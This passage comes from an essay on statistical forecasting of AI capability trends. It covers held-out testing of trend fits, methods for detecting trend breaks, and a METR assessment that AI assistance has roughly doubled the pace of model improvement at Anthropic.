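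A pooled slope may be about right for predicting the effect of a cap on an entire industry's compute over several years, but far too steep for a cap on a single training run. The scores in the table aren't enough to determine which case applies.

### Trend forecasts that came out too low

Trend forecasts can at least be tested by hiding the recent data and checking whether the older data would have predicted it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for the capability index. A straight line fitted to the best models up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that point was a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The team deliberately chose a cutoff as close to the worst case as possible, so the small error is fairly encouraging for straight-line forecasts.

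It is much harder to say when a trend has changed. The April 2024 break in the capability index came several months before the first reasoning model. Progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, just under the team's twofold threshold for an acceleration. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

On simulated data, the team's search for breaks detected a true doubling of the pace within two to three months when the noise was moderate. Its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently accelerated, an alarm raises that probability to only about 23%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. The team recommends treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

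In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that the recent trend was faster. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every seven months gives roughly 35 hours by December, and doubling every four months gives nearly 80. Cotra seems not to have allowed enough for faster progress, though the measurement was noisy and the miss may be smaller than it looks.

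### A faster pace at Anthropic

In November 2026, new evidence suggested that the conditions behind all these fits had changed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

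According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

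Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the METR team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. The team tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

This is a problem for any model that ties progress to compute alone. The capability index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons in the Rosetta Stone data, so doubling the pace on the index should roughly double the growth rate of horizons. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year, up from 3.9-fold, to produce that doubling. In the version with research labour, if compute kept growing as before, effective labour would have to grow about 40-fold a year to sustain the new pace. A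 one-time jump in labour would also speed up progress, but the effect would fade as new ideas became harder to find.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same relationship in the other direction. If training compute grows no faster, doubling the growth rate of effective compute requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The share from the capability index is consistent with this. If methods supplied 54% of the former growth, they must now supply 154% of it, which is 2.9 times their old contribution. Because experiments also need compute, Cotra estimates that AI would have had to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive at first, and perhaps 10 times by now. Their productivity would have to keep rising to sustain the new pace.

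Cotra notes that if the speed-up instead reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is based on one change of pace, measured over about twelve months at one company, and assumes that each gain in productivity leads to another at least as large. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its reasons, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark figures but not the argument about causes.

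Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This is the publication problem again, since a pooled dataset contains only the models that companies chose to release, in the order they released them. Informed forecasters also missed the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

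### Scoring forecasts on later models

A forecaster can't prevent such breaks but can show how well a method performed through earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this well. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of progress, including the capability index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For each measure, the researchers fitted every curve to the early data, predicted the values for all later models, then added one more model to the early data and repeated the process. The main measure of accuracy, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months. They also dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks, to check whether the same curve still performed best.

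Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the most accurate forecasts, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. But several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

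Held-out scoring has limits. Nobody would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models before such models existed, so part of that curve's success is due to hindsight. Errors over six months are also of little use for judging a forecast for 2033. Which curve does best can change as data arrive, too. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential trend fitted its horizons much better than a hyperbolic one, but a year later several faster-than-exponential curves were among the best.

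A forecast interval should cover the choice of curve as well as the scatter around one curve. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, two years of growth gives about 130 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 770 if it doubles every four. An interval calculated from either trend alone would leave out the other, and neither projection includes the uncertainty in the 12-hour starting figure.

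The capability index has the same problem. The Rosetta Stone paper extrapolated the index's average pace of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, to October 2028. Over three years this gives a rise of 1.65 units, with an interval of about 1.35 to 2.0. If the whole frontier had sped up by even 1.4 times, METR's lower estimate, the rise would be 2.3 units, which is outside the interval. The paper warned that a compute slowdown or AI help with research could break the trend, but the interval doesn't account for either.

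It also helps to state where a measurement or forecast stops being valid, as METR did with its 16-hour limit and Whitfill and colleagues did by excluding progress driven by AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues' central claim, that horizons grow in proportion to compute, will need a different kind of test from the ones Epoch AI ran. Later models can show within months that a trend forecast is wrong, but a forecast about slower compute growth can be tested only once that growth slows, and only if the slowdown has a cause other than a change in methods.
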